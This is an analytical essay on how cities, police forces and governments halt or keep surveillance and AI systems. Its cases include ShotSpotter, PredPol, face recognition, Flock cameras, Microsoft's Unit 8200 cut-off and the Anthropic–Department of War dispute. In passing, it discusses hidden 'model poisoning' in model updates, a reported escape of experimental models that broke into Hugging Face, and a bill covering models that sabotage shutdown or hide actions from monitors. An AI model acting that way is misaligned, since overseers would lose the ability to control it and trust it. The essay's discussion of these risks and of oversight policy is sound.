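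SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* criticised the study as a descriptive comparison that could not establish cause and did not measure unreported gunfire. Both points are correct, and the researchers have said they did not conclude that the shutdown caused the improvement. Several aldermen planned to challenge the study's methods at a hearing in June 2026, but the committee lost its quorum, according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

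Both sides may be describing real effects. Eric Piza, a criminologist at Northeastern University, found that ShotSpotter helped police respond faster, locate victims and recover evidence, but did not reduce gun violence. A city can reach more shooting victims sooner and still keep other callers waiting. Chicago would have to compare the lives saved among shooting victims with the harm done to other callers, and nobody has published reliable figures for both.

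### Crime after the shutdown

In the beats that lost ShotSpotter, violent crime fell by 11.3% and homicides by 32.1% between the first nine months of 2024 and of 2025. This counts against the warnings that crime would surge, but it is very weak evidence that the shutdown helped. Homicides also fell by 33.6% in the hot spots where the police had concentrated their efforts, and by 63.2% in the hot spots where the city's Peacekeepers programme sent trained outreach workers.

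Falling homicides do not refute the Crime Lab's finding either, because deaths can fall while each shooting victim becomes less likely to survive. If an area has 1,000 shooting victims one year, of whom 17% die, and 700 the next, of whom 21% die, deaths fall from 170 to 147. Repeating the Crime Lab's comparison along the same district boundaries after September 2024 would be a fairer test, since it would show whether the gap in survival closed.

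### Two years without a replacement

The mayor promised a better system, and the city asked for bids in February 2025. The new system had to cover all of Chicago and report incidents within 60 seconds with 95% accuracy, according to WTTW News' *Steep Drop in Homicides Continued for Full Year After ShotSpotter Was Removed* (2025). The city will find the accuracy requirement difficult to check, because police evidence confirmed a gun crime for only one ShotSpotter alert in eleven. Officials would probably need to fire test shots at known times and places.

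Nine companies bid to replace ShotSpotter in Chicago, including its maker, SoundThinking. In June 2026 the chief procurement officer told the city council not to expect a contract before February 2027, according to CBS News' *Johnson administration tells Chicago City Council finding ShotSpotter replacement could take 8*. Aldermen also heard that the city does not own the data ShotSpotter collected in Chicago, which makes it harder to compare the old system with the new bids.

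In an advisory referendum on 3 November 2026, more than 72% of voters said Chicago should restart gunshot detection. The city had planned to test one company's technology but then opened the trial to every firm on its shortlist, including SoundThinking. The procurement officer said the referendum played a role in the change, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*.

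Two weeks after the referendum, the council voted 43 to 7 for a measure telling her to award a contract within 30 days. If she has not done so after 60 days, she only has to explain why in writing, so CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand* called the vote "largely symbolic". David Moore, an alderman who had voted to keep ShotSpotter in 2024, opposed the measure because he feared losing bidders would sue. The mayor said he would finish the trial first.

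Johnson could let the old contract lapse without anyone's agreement, but a new one requires bids, tests and negotiations that his administration controls. If the referendum is a fair guide, the shutdown has therefore continued after the public stopped supporting it.

### LASER and PredPol in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department began Operation LASER in 2011. The program directed officers to places with gun and gang violence and produced a list of "chronic offenders" whom officers tracked and interviewed. The department also used PredPol, which ranked only places. In the summer of 2018, activists led by the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition demanded a review, and the civilian Police Commission ordered an audit. Chief Michel Moore suspended the list of offenders that August, before the audit results were in.

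The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General published its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* in March 2019. CBS News reported that almost half of the "chronic offenders" had no more than one arrest for a violent crime, a serious fault in a list meant to identify the most dangerous people. The inspector general also criticised informal training and inconsistent use, and could not determine the programme's effect on crime.

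Of the 233 people then active on the list, 84% were Latino or African American. The inspector general did not call this an overrepresentation, because the share was similar among people arrested for violent crimes. According to Courthouse News, Stop LAPD Spying argues that the tools rely on data from racial profiling. Comparing the list with arrests can't rebut that argument, because police decide whom to arrest.

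Moore told the commission in early April 2019 that he would drop the list, and wrote that crime strategies "are never static" (Police Magazine, 2019). Commissioners questioned him the following Tuesday, and he ended the rest of LASER the next day (Los Angeles Times, *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders*, 2019). He said the department would not use programmes that failed to produce results, but he still believed data-driven strategies improved policing and safety.

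By that standard, PredPol should have been at risk too. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* describes how the same audit failed to find a measurable benefit from it. Moore still kept PredPol, and in October 2019 the commission's president asked the inspector general to continue monitoring it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). PredPol may have seemed less objectionable because it marked squares on a map rather than listing people by name.

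Los Angeles police chief Michel Moore ended the department's use of PredPol, a predictive policing program, in April 2020, citing the financial strain of the pandemic. The department then adopted what it called data-informed, community-focused policing, which critics considered largely the same practice under a new name. Because Moore based the decision on budget, it did not settle whether such software worked, and a later chief with more money could buy it again without addressing the inspector general's audit of the program.

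### Chicago's list of likely shooters and victims

Chicago's police used a score called the Strategic Subject List to estimate how likely a person was to shoot someone or be shot. Its defenders hoped that police and social workers could reach those people before any violence occurred. In 2016, researchers at the RAND Corporation evaluated an early version and found that being on the list did not change people's chances of becoming victims, but that police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. This suggests that officers had used it as a list of suspects.

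The department stopped using the scores in late 2019, before the city's inspector general published his criticisms in January 2020. These included unreliable scores, poor training and the use of arrests that had never led to convictions.

The police kept their place-based tools. Analysts at district centres, which first opened in 2017, continued to forecast crime and pass on ShotSpotter alerts. These centres did not score individuals, so they were more an existing alternative than a replacement.

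### A private camera network in New Orleans

New Orleans banned police face recognition in 2020 and allowed it within narrow limits two years later. Meanwhile, Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, put its own cameras on bars, hotels and homes. More than 200 of the cameras could recognise faces. French (2025) reported that for two years the group's software compared passers-by with a list of wanted people and sent possible matches to officers through an app, although city policy forbade such surveillance.

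Project NOLA bought the cameras itself, so the city council could not stop the alerts by cancelling a purchase. In April 2025, New Orleans police chief Anne Kirkpatrick told her officers to stop receiving them. The pause first covered the district that includes the French Quarter and became citywide a few weeks later, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*.

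Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) links Kirkpatrick's decision to questions from The Washington Post, which published its investigation in May. According to Michigan Public (2025), Kirkpatrick says she concluded before the story came out that the arrangement might break the ordinance. The two accounts are compatible because reporters normally question officials before publishing.

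The pause stopped the automatic alerts to police but left the network running. When ten inmates escaped from the city's jail on 16 May, Project NOLA's system identified two of them in the French Quarter, and police caught both. According to Reason, Kirkpatrick said this was exactly why the technology was critical, and that it was well within the ordinance.

The escape is the best argument for live alerts, since a match is most useful while the wanted person is still nearby. Kirkpatrick also cited the attack of 1 January 2025, in which a driver hit a crowd on Bourbon Street, but that example is weaker. The Metropolitan Crime Commission says camera footage helped officers trace the attacker and establish that he had acted alone, but neither task requires a live search of everyone's face.

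Kirkpatrick asked the council to loosen the ordinance, and the council put off its decision in September 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Project NOLA, the private operator, then cut off all police access to its cameras, a broader restriction than Kirkpatrick had imposed as police chief. It restored viewing and playback after meeting with her on 4 November, but the live alerts stayed off, Biometric Update reported.

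Bruce Reilly of Voice of the Experienced, a New Orleans advocacy group, complained in The Lens' *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (2026) that nobody had been held accountable for the years in which officers received the alerts. The council had passed a rule, but the alerts continued until the chief acted on it.

### Milwaukee and Essex

Milwaukee's police had no face-recognition software and asked other agencies to run searches for them. They disclosed this in April 2025 while negotiating with Biometrica, a company that would have provided access to the technology in exchange for 2.5 million mugshots. At a hearing on 5 February 2026, a member of the Fire and Police Commission asked whether the searches were continuing. An inspector said they were, "as needed", according to Morales and Gutierrez (2026) in *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology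 in Milwaukee*. The department had no written procedure for the searches.

Commissioners openly discussed ordering the chief, Jeffrey Norman, to stop. The next day the department announced that he would ban all use of the technology by its officers. This included the borrowed searches, which a ban on buying software would have allowed to continue. The department described the decision as voluntary, but an order from the commission was a real possibility.

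Norman said his officers had used face recognition only for violent crime. FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned* reported that the police union wanted safeguards instead of a ban, arguing that the technology gives detectives leads but doesn't replace further investigation. That was difficult to argue before the commission because the department had been running searches since at least 2022 without the written safeguards the union wanted.

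Ten days after the police ban, the county sheriff, Denita Ball, revealed that she had signed an agreement of intent with Biometrica. Kilmer (2026) reported in *Sheriff Ball Changes Course on Facial Recognition* that she dropped the plan "at this time" on 27 February. Blake (2026) reported in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* that the police ban was still in place in September, although earlier searches remained part of criminal cases.

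Essex Police suspended its facial recognition cameras over conflicting test results. The cameras were already off when the Information Commissioner's Office audited the force in November 2025, so the audit did not prompt the suspension. By 20 March 2026 the cameras had been off for nearly seven months. The force had by then revised its policies and updated the software, and was about to resume using the cameras, according to Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026).

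The British government bases its case for live face recognition on arrests, with the Home Office crediting the technology with more than 1,300 in London of people suspected of serious crimes between January 2024 and September 2025, according to Sky News' *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* (2026). The figure does not show how many of those people the police would have found anyway. Big Brother Watch replies that the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime in Essex. However, cameras could help catch wanted people without changing the crime rate.

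### What made officials act

| System | Who stopped it | What prompted the stop | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter, Chicago | Mayor | A campaign promise | No replacement by November 2026 |
| LASER | Chief | An audit and questions from the police board | PredPol continued for another year |
| PredPol | Chief | Budget pressure | A new data-based patrol strategy |
| Strategic Subject List | Police department | No single clear trigger, after a critical evaluation | Place-based forecasting continued |
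| Live alerts, New Orleans | Chief | Legal doubts and a newspaper's questions | Chief asked for looser rules |
| Face recognition, Milwaukee | Chief | A public hearing and a possible order | Ban still in force in September 2026 |
| Live face recognition, Essex | Police force | Conflicting test results | Force prepared to resume |

An audit seems to work best when the body that ordered it can question the chief about the results. LASER ended within about a month of its audit. Chicago's inspector general published equally unfavorable figures about ShotSpotter, but the system ran for three more years and ended only after voters had elected a mayor who opposed it.

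The reason for a stop also affects how easily officials can reverse it. Essex Police could resume deployments once they had dealt with the test results, and Kirkpatrick could restart the alerts if the council changed the ordinance. Milwaukee's chief cited public trust, which a software update cannot restore, so he would probably have to win over the same commissioners and residents first.

No court ordered any of these seven stops, but lawsuits had some influence. A Milwaukee commissioner cited the settlements that Detroit and other cities had paid for wrongful arrests. In London, a legal settlement was one of several pressures on the police before they closed the Gangs Matrix. The risk of being sued can also delay a restart, as David Moore's vote in Chicago shows.

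## Suppliers and control of the technical switch

A mayor or police chief can order a stop, but the person who has to carry it out may work for the supplier. Depending on the system, the switch may be a server that a technician can unplug, an account that a cloud company can close, or a camera on a pole. It may also be a contract term, or the training that makes a model refuse certain tasks. The switch's location determines who can stop a system against its users' wishes, and who can keep one running after its customer has ordered a stop.

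### Where a switch can sit

| Location | Who can use it | What can defeat or weaken the stop |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's own servers | The agency's technicians | The agency may not want to stop, and outsiders can't easily check that it has |
| A supplier's cloud | The supplier at once, or the agency by closing its accounts | The agency may have moved its data elsewhere, or the supplier may keep copies |
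| Devices in the street | Anyone entitled to remove, cover or disconnect them | The supplier may own the devices and put them back, and stored images remain |
| A contract term | Either side, by enforcing the term or ending the contract | The supplier may never learn that the customer broke the term |
| Training of the next model version | The supplier, by making the model refuse some tasks | The agency can keep the old version or buy from a competitor |

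The last row applies mainly to language models. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces. If a supplier gives an agency a copy of the weights to run on its own machines, the supplier may be unable to access that copy afterwards. The supplier can still decide how the next version will behave, and the agency can decide whether to install it.

### Flock's cameras

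Flock Safety, an American company, rents number-plate cameras to police forces and keeps the images on servers it manages. A city that orders a shutdown therefore depends on Flock to take down the cameras, stop collecting images and block access to the stored data.

In August 2025, Evanston, a suburb of Chicago, told Flock to switch off the city's 19 license plate cameras and gave notice that it was ending the contract. A state audit had found that Flock let US Customs and Border Protection search Illinois plate data, which state law restricts. Flock took down most of the fixed cameras, then reinstalled them in September without the city's permission, according to the Evanston RoundTable, a local news site. Evanston sent a cease-and-desist letter, and workers covered the cameras with plastic bags and tape.

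The bags were crude but sensible, because the city could not inspect Flock's servers and so had no independent way to confirm that a camera was off. Anyone could see that a covered lens recorded no number plates. But covering the cameras did nothing about images already collected. To confirm a full shutdown, Evanston would have needed access logs and proof of deletion, which only Flock could supply.

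Flock generally answers such complaints by saying that its customers own their data and choose which other agencies can search it. In August 2025 its chief executive, Garrett Langley, acknowledged that the company had run limited pilot programmes with federal agencies and had communicated poorly. He said it had paused the programmes. These admissions weaken Flock's answer, because a city can't make an informed choice about sharing if it doesn't know who has access.

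A council that relies on its control of spending can't stop a system that the supplier is willing to provide free. In May 2025 Denver's council voted unanimously against a $666,000 extension of the city's contract with Flock. Mayor Mike Johnston extended the contract anyway in October, with new limits on sharing data. Flock charged nothing for this extension, so it didn't need approval from the council, which votes only on contracts worth $500,000 or more.

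### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off part of its cloud service to Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, had reported on 6 August that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Much of the material was stored in a data centre in the Netherlands.

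Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. Microsoft had not read the customer's files and relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the unit used.

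The withdrawal was narrow, and Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity services. The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article and, according to sources, planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If so, Microsoft's withdrawal did not stop the surveillance.

A cloud company can disable an account in minutes, but Microsoft took seven weeks to establish the facts, which was ample time for a customer to leave. Freezing the account before investigating would have locked an intelligence agency out of its own files on the basis of a newspaper report, which few governments would tolerate from a supplier. Microsoft's terms already banned mass surveillance of civilians, but the company did not look at the customer's content and had not detected a breach before journalists did.

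### Anthropic's two limits

The most important legal dispute over a supplier's control concerns Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what followed.

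Anthropic's terms for the department already allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

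Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. It also thought Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons. The Defence Department held that the government, not a supplier, decides how to use a tool within the law. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department.

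Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

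On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as War six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even unrelated business.

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic, made the department's written case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and wrote that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

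Michael later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told attendees the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. This could be seen as an offer of flexibility or a demand for a veto, and both sides were probably sincere. Either way, calling a company is a poor procedure for an urgent operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. But he identified no attempt to stop that use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to it.

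The court found that Anthropic had no backdoor. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that once a model is running on the department's systems, the company cannot access, alter or shut it down, or see what users ask it. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the contractual limits on a model already in use, and could not easily discover a breach.

The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael had sworn that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only new versions of Claude. By the summer, government lawyers described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly train harmful behaviour into an update.

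Claude can't be patched like ordinary software, so each update is a newly trained model that replaces the old one. The department and its cloud providers test every version before approving it. These tests are a safeguard, but they can miss rare faults. Suppose a supplier hid a fault that appeared in one relevant prompt in 10,000. A test with 1,000 relevant prompts would have about a 10% chance of triggering it, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 prompts. A refusal that the supplier has openly declared is much easier to find, because the testers know what to ask.

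It is therefore reasonable to fear hidden faults in a language model, but this concern applies to every supplier's models. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It said the difference was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic.

### Two courts, two statutes

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". In her view, Congress meant covert attacks, not a company openly insisting on contract terms.

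Hegseth had also skipped required steps. His notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael's office, although department rules required it to come from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute supported banning contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin did not order the department to keep using Claude, and said it was free to choose another supplier.

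The department had made a second designation under a different law, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and on 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one.

| | District court, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September |
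|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also extracting data, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Anthropic's limits | Open contract terms, outside the definition | Restrictions trained into Claude, inside the definition |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No |
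| Effect | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Department may exclude Claude from its systems and defence contract work |

The difference in wording explains much of the disagreement. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive. On that reading, Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks, and the statute covered what a supplier does to a product regardless of the supplier's reasons.

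This reasoning concerns how Anthropic trains its models, so the lack of a backdoor did not win the company its case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority also relied on past refusals of requests from government users. Lin had discussed one such episode, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She noted that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem, and found no sign that the agency thought the limits malicious.

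The majority is right that an unexpected refusal can be dangerous, whatever the motive behind it. A model that stops halfway through sorting intercepted messages during an attack may do as much harm as a sabotaged one. But developers train nearly all commercial language models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, the statute could apply to most of them, and the main limit would be the secretary's judgment of how serious a risk each one poses.

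The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin stressed that the government acted the day after Amodei publicly rejected its terms. That timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hegseth had set the deadline two days before Amodei's statement. Two documents from Michael are stronger evidence for her view. His memorandum lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen, and in an email on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, he told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The appeals court found instead that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, a reason the memorandum also gives.

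Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for use against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national-security threat.

Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had extended a law about hostile foreign actors to practically every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had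 announced no decision by then, which leaves both rulings in place. The department may therefore exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts but may not enforce the wider bans.

### Removing Claude

Several civilian agencies cut off Claude quickly. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration announced that it was suspending Anthropic's models on a platform it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. Homeland Security's leaders told staff to set up firewall blocks. Where staff reached Claude through a website or a shared platform, agencies could cut them off just by closing the connection.

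The Department of War took more than seven months to stop using Anthropic's products. Its chief information officer had ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, or by around the end of August. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration still under way on 11 September. A spokesperson confirmed in October that the department had stopped using the products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

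Unnamed people told the BBC that the department had used Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering until the week before that announcement. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which relays the BBC's report, says Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. Analysts used Maven to review satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models then helped identify possible military targets and prepare one-page reports for commanders.

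Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed how hard it is to remove such a model once it is integrated. Her explanation is plausible, but the department has not said why it missed the deadline. Anthropic, the supplier, had offered to help with the move, so there is no sign that it caused the delay.

The department reportedly relied on Claude in operations against Iran for months after calling it an unacceptable risk. Officials may have had no adequate substitute, but their continued use of Claude suggests that they did not expect Anthropic to sabotage the copies they already had.

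### Whether a supplier should have a veto

When a supplier limits how its model may be used, an agency needs the company's agreement to go beyond that limit. This second check is most valuable for secret programmes, where public oversight is weak. A supplier that refuses in advance to let its model sort through Americans' messages can prevent the harm without having to discover it.

Suppliers also know things about their products that buyers don't. Anthropic's doubts about Claude's reliability came from training and testing it, and a manufacturer that thinks its product is unfit for a dangerous use should say so. This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Claude might be quite good at sorting Americans' messages. The objection to that use is political and moral, and a company has no special authority on such questions.

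Opponents of supplier control object that the public has no vote on who runs the company or what it decides. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. A chief executive can also change his mind, sell the company or give way to a large customer. Another supplier might use the same power to protect a favoured politician from investigation.

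The objection is strongest against a veto that a company can use during an operation. Commanders and analysts can plan around a limit they have known about since they signed the contract, but not around a supplier that may interpret an unclear clause against them without warning. The appeals court's concern about a dispute over an overseas operation is an example of this problem. A better contract would list the forbidden uses precisely, name who settles disagreements, require a long notice period before the supplier withdraws the service, and ban unannounced changes to what the model refuses to do.

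A supplier that withholds its product may delay a programme or make it worse, but it can't end the programme while a competitor will do the work. The department signed agreements with Google, xAI and OpenAI during the dispute, and Unit 8200 reportedly moved its data. Both sides tend to exaggerate how much a supplier can stop. Because agencies can switch suppliers, one supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for a law on surveillance.

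The government could also have secured a reliable supplier without the February measures. It could have ended the contract and bought another model, as Lin pointed out, and nobody disputes its right to do that. A penalty that threatens a company's other business gives every supplier a reason to keep quiet about faults in its product. An agency would then lose some of the information it needs to decide when to stop a system.

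### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the model down. The secretary of homeland security could order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026.

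The bill covers AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing power. It applies only if the developer offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary would update these definitions every year.

An order requires a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage also counts. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement or a judge's.

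The order must be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry it out itself, without giving Homeland Security direct access to its servers. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Federal officials would verify compliance by audit or inspection, a kind of check Evanston lacked. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

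A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order and 60 days to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit. Asking for reconsideration would not pause the order, and the request would count as refused if the secretary did not answer within five days. These terms are reasonable for an emergency suspension, but the bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a temporary stop could last until the secretary lifts it or a court intervenes.

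The bill would do little about the failures that most often harm people in police and intelligence work. A false face match that leads to an arrest would not be a covered incident, and most face-matching software would probably fall outside the bill anyway because it costs far too little to train. The bill also would not apply if an agency deliberately used a language model for illegal surveillance and the model did as its users asked. It would apply if a model that sorts intercepted messages began hiding its actions from the agency's monitoring system.

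It also contains no exemption for government deployments. Anthropic had no way to shut down the copies of Claude on the Department of War's systems. If the duty to maintain a switch extends to such copies, the developer would need the kind of remote access that the department feared and that the White House, in its June memorandum, told agencies to control. If the duty covers only the developer's own servers, a shutdown order would leave the government's copies running. Congress should clarify which copies the duty covers, because the current text leaves this open.

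Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks officials are very unlikely to be able to use the shutdown power fast enough to stop a cyberattack, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He also expects companies to do only the federal minimum. His first point is persuasive for attacks that last minutes, but less so for a faulty model that stays in use for weeks. Any safety standard carries the second risk, which would matter most if companies already did more than the bill requires.

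Reason also reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to one incident, in which experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The dates don't support this, because the sponsors' printed draft is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its role. The bill also might not have covered the incident, because the models were experimental and under test. It excludes events during structured testing and applies to technology that a company makes available to others.

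In August Lieu called for Congress to pass the bill this year, citing unauthorised hacks by advanced models whose developers keep the weights private (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). Those are the models a developer can most easily switch off. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and an order to the company would not shut that copy down.

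## Why officials keep systems running

Even a diligent, honest official may leave a system running when she has the authority and technical means to stop it and good reason to doubt that it works. If she stops it, people may blame her for whatever goes wrong next, whereas most of the harm it does while running falls on strangers.

### What weighs on the decision

Suppose a police chief suspects that her face-recognition cameras do more harm than good. If she switches them off and a man on the watchlist then kills someone, reporters will ask whether the cameras would have caught him. If she leaves them on and he kills someone anyway, she can say that the force used every tool it had.

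The harm from false alerts seldom affects her. Mr Hale might lose an afternoon, or his job if an officer arrests him, but he may never learn that software picked him out. If he does find out and sues, the city will probably pay.

Money already spent on a system can also discourage a chief from shutting it down. This money is a sunk cost, meaning she can't recover it whatever she decides, so it should not affect her choice. But if she cancels a five-year contract in its second year, she has to explain why she signed it, whereas if she lets it run, she can leave that question to her successor.

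The monthly figures will probably make the cameras look good, since agencies tend to report what is easy to count. The NSA defended its phone-records programme to Judge Walton partly by citing the number of reports it had sent to the FBI. Alert counts are a worse measure, because false alerts add to the total. In the example of the million people, software that produced twice as many false alerts would look almost twice as productive.

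Agencies gradually lose the ability to work without a system. Detectives who used to search photographs by hand retire or change jobs, and after a few years nobody remembers how the unit managed without the software. Unlike money already spent, this loss is a good reason to hesitate before shutting the system down. The Department of War took more than seven months to remove Claude after calling its supplier a security risk.

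Secrecy spares intelligence officials many of the complaints that would reach a police chief. Harper (2025), in *Counterterrorism Security Conundrums and the Demerits of Watch-Listing*, told a Senate committee that it also keeps people out of court. They often can't prove that a secret programme affected them without government documents, and the government withholds the documents because the programme is secret. (Jim Harper is a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.)

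### A model of the choice

A simple comparison captures most of these pressures. In a given year, the official keeps the system on when:

chance of blame for an event after a stop × cost of that blame > share of the system's harm that returns to the official × total harm

In an example with invented numbers, stopping the cameras carries a 5% chance that people will blame the chief for a later attack or crime, and the blame would do 100 units of damage to her reputation and career. Her expected loss from stopping them is 0.05 × 100 = 5. The cameras do 30 units of harm a year, and a tenth of that harm reaches her through complaints, lawsuits and bad press. Her loss from leaving them on is only 0.1 × 30 = 3, so she leaves them on.

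The calculation is different for society. If the cameras have a 0.002 chance each year of preventing an attack that would do 1,000 units of harm, they prevent an average of 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 units of harm a year. They cause 30 units a year, so stopping them would be better for society.

The answers differ partly because the chief feels only a tenth of the harm. Her 5% chance of blame is also 25 times the chance that the cameras would have prevented an attack. People may blame her for any attack after the stop, even one the cameras would have missed.

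The official would shut the system down if she bore more than a sixth of the harm, or if her chance of being blamed for the shutdown fell below 3%. Sunk costs and lost skills make a shutdown less likely by giving her more to lose from it, and secrecy does so by reducing the share of the harm she bears.

### Research on blame

Political scientists have long thought that blame weighs heavily on officials. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Brookings' *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013) connects this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described. If an attack follows a switch-off, the loss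 is vivid, but hardly anyone notices if the switch-off leads the police to wrongly stop fewer people that year.

Career officials answer to elected politicians. Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen found that performance data made these politicians more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible only when the results were poor, according to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise*. A manager who measures her system therefore risks blame for bad results and can expect little credit for good ones, so she may prefer not to measure it.

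Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish between avoiding blame in anticipation of trouble and avoiding it in reaction to trouble. A chief who leaves a questionable system running is protecting herself in advance. Her motive is hard to study because if no scandal follows, nobody asks why she did it.

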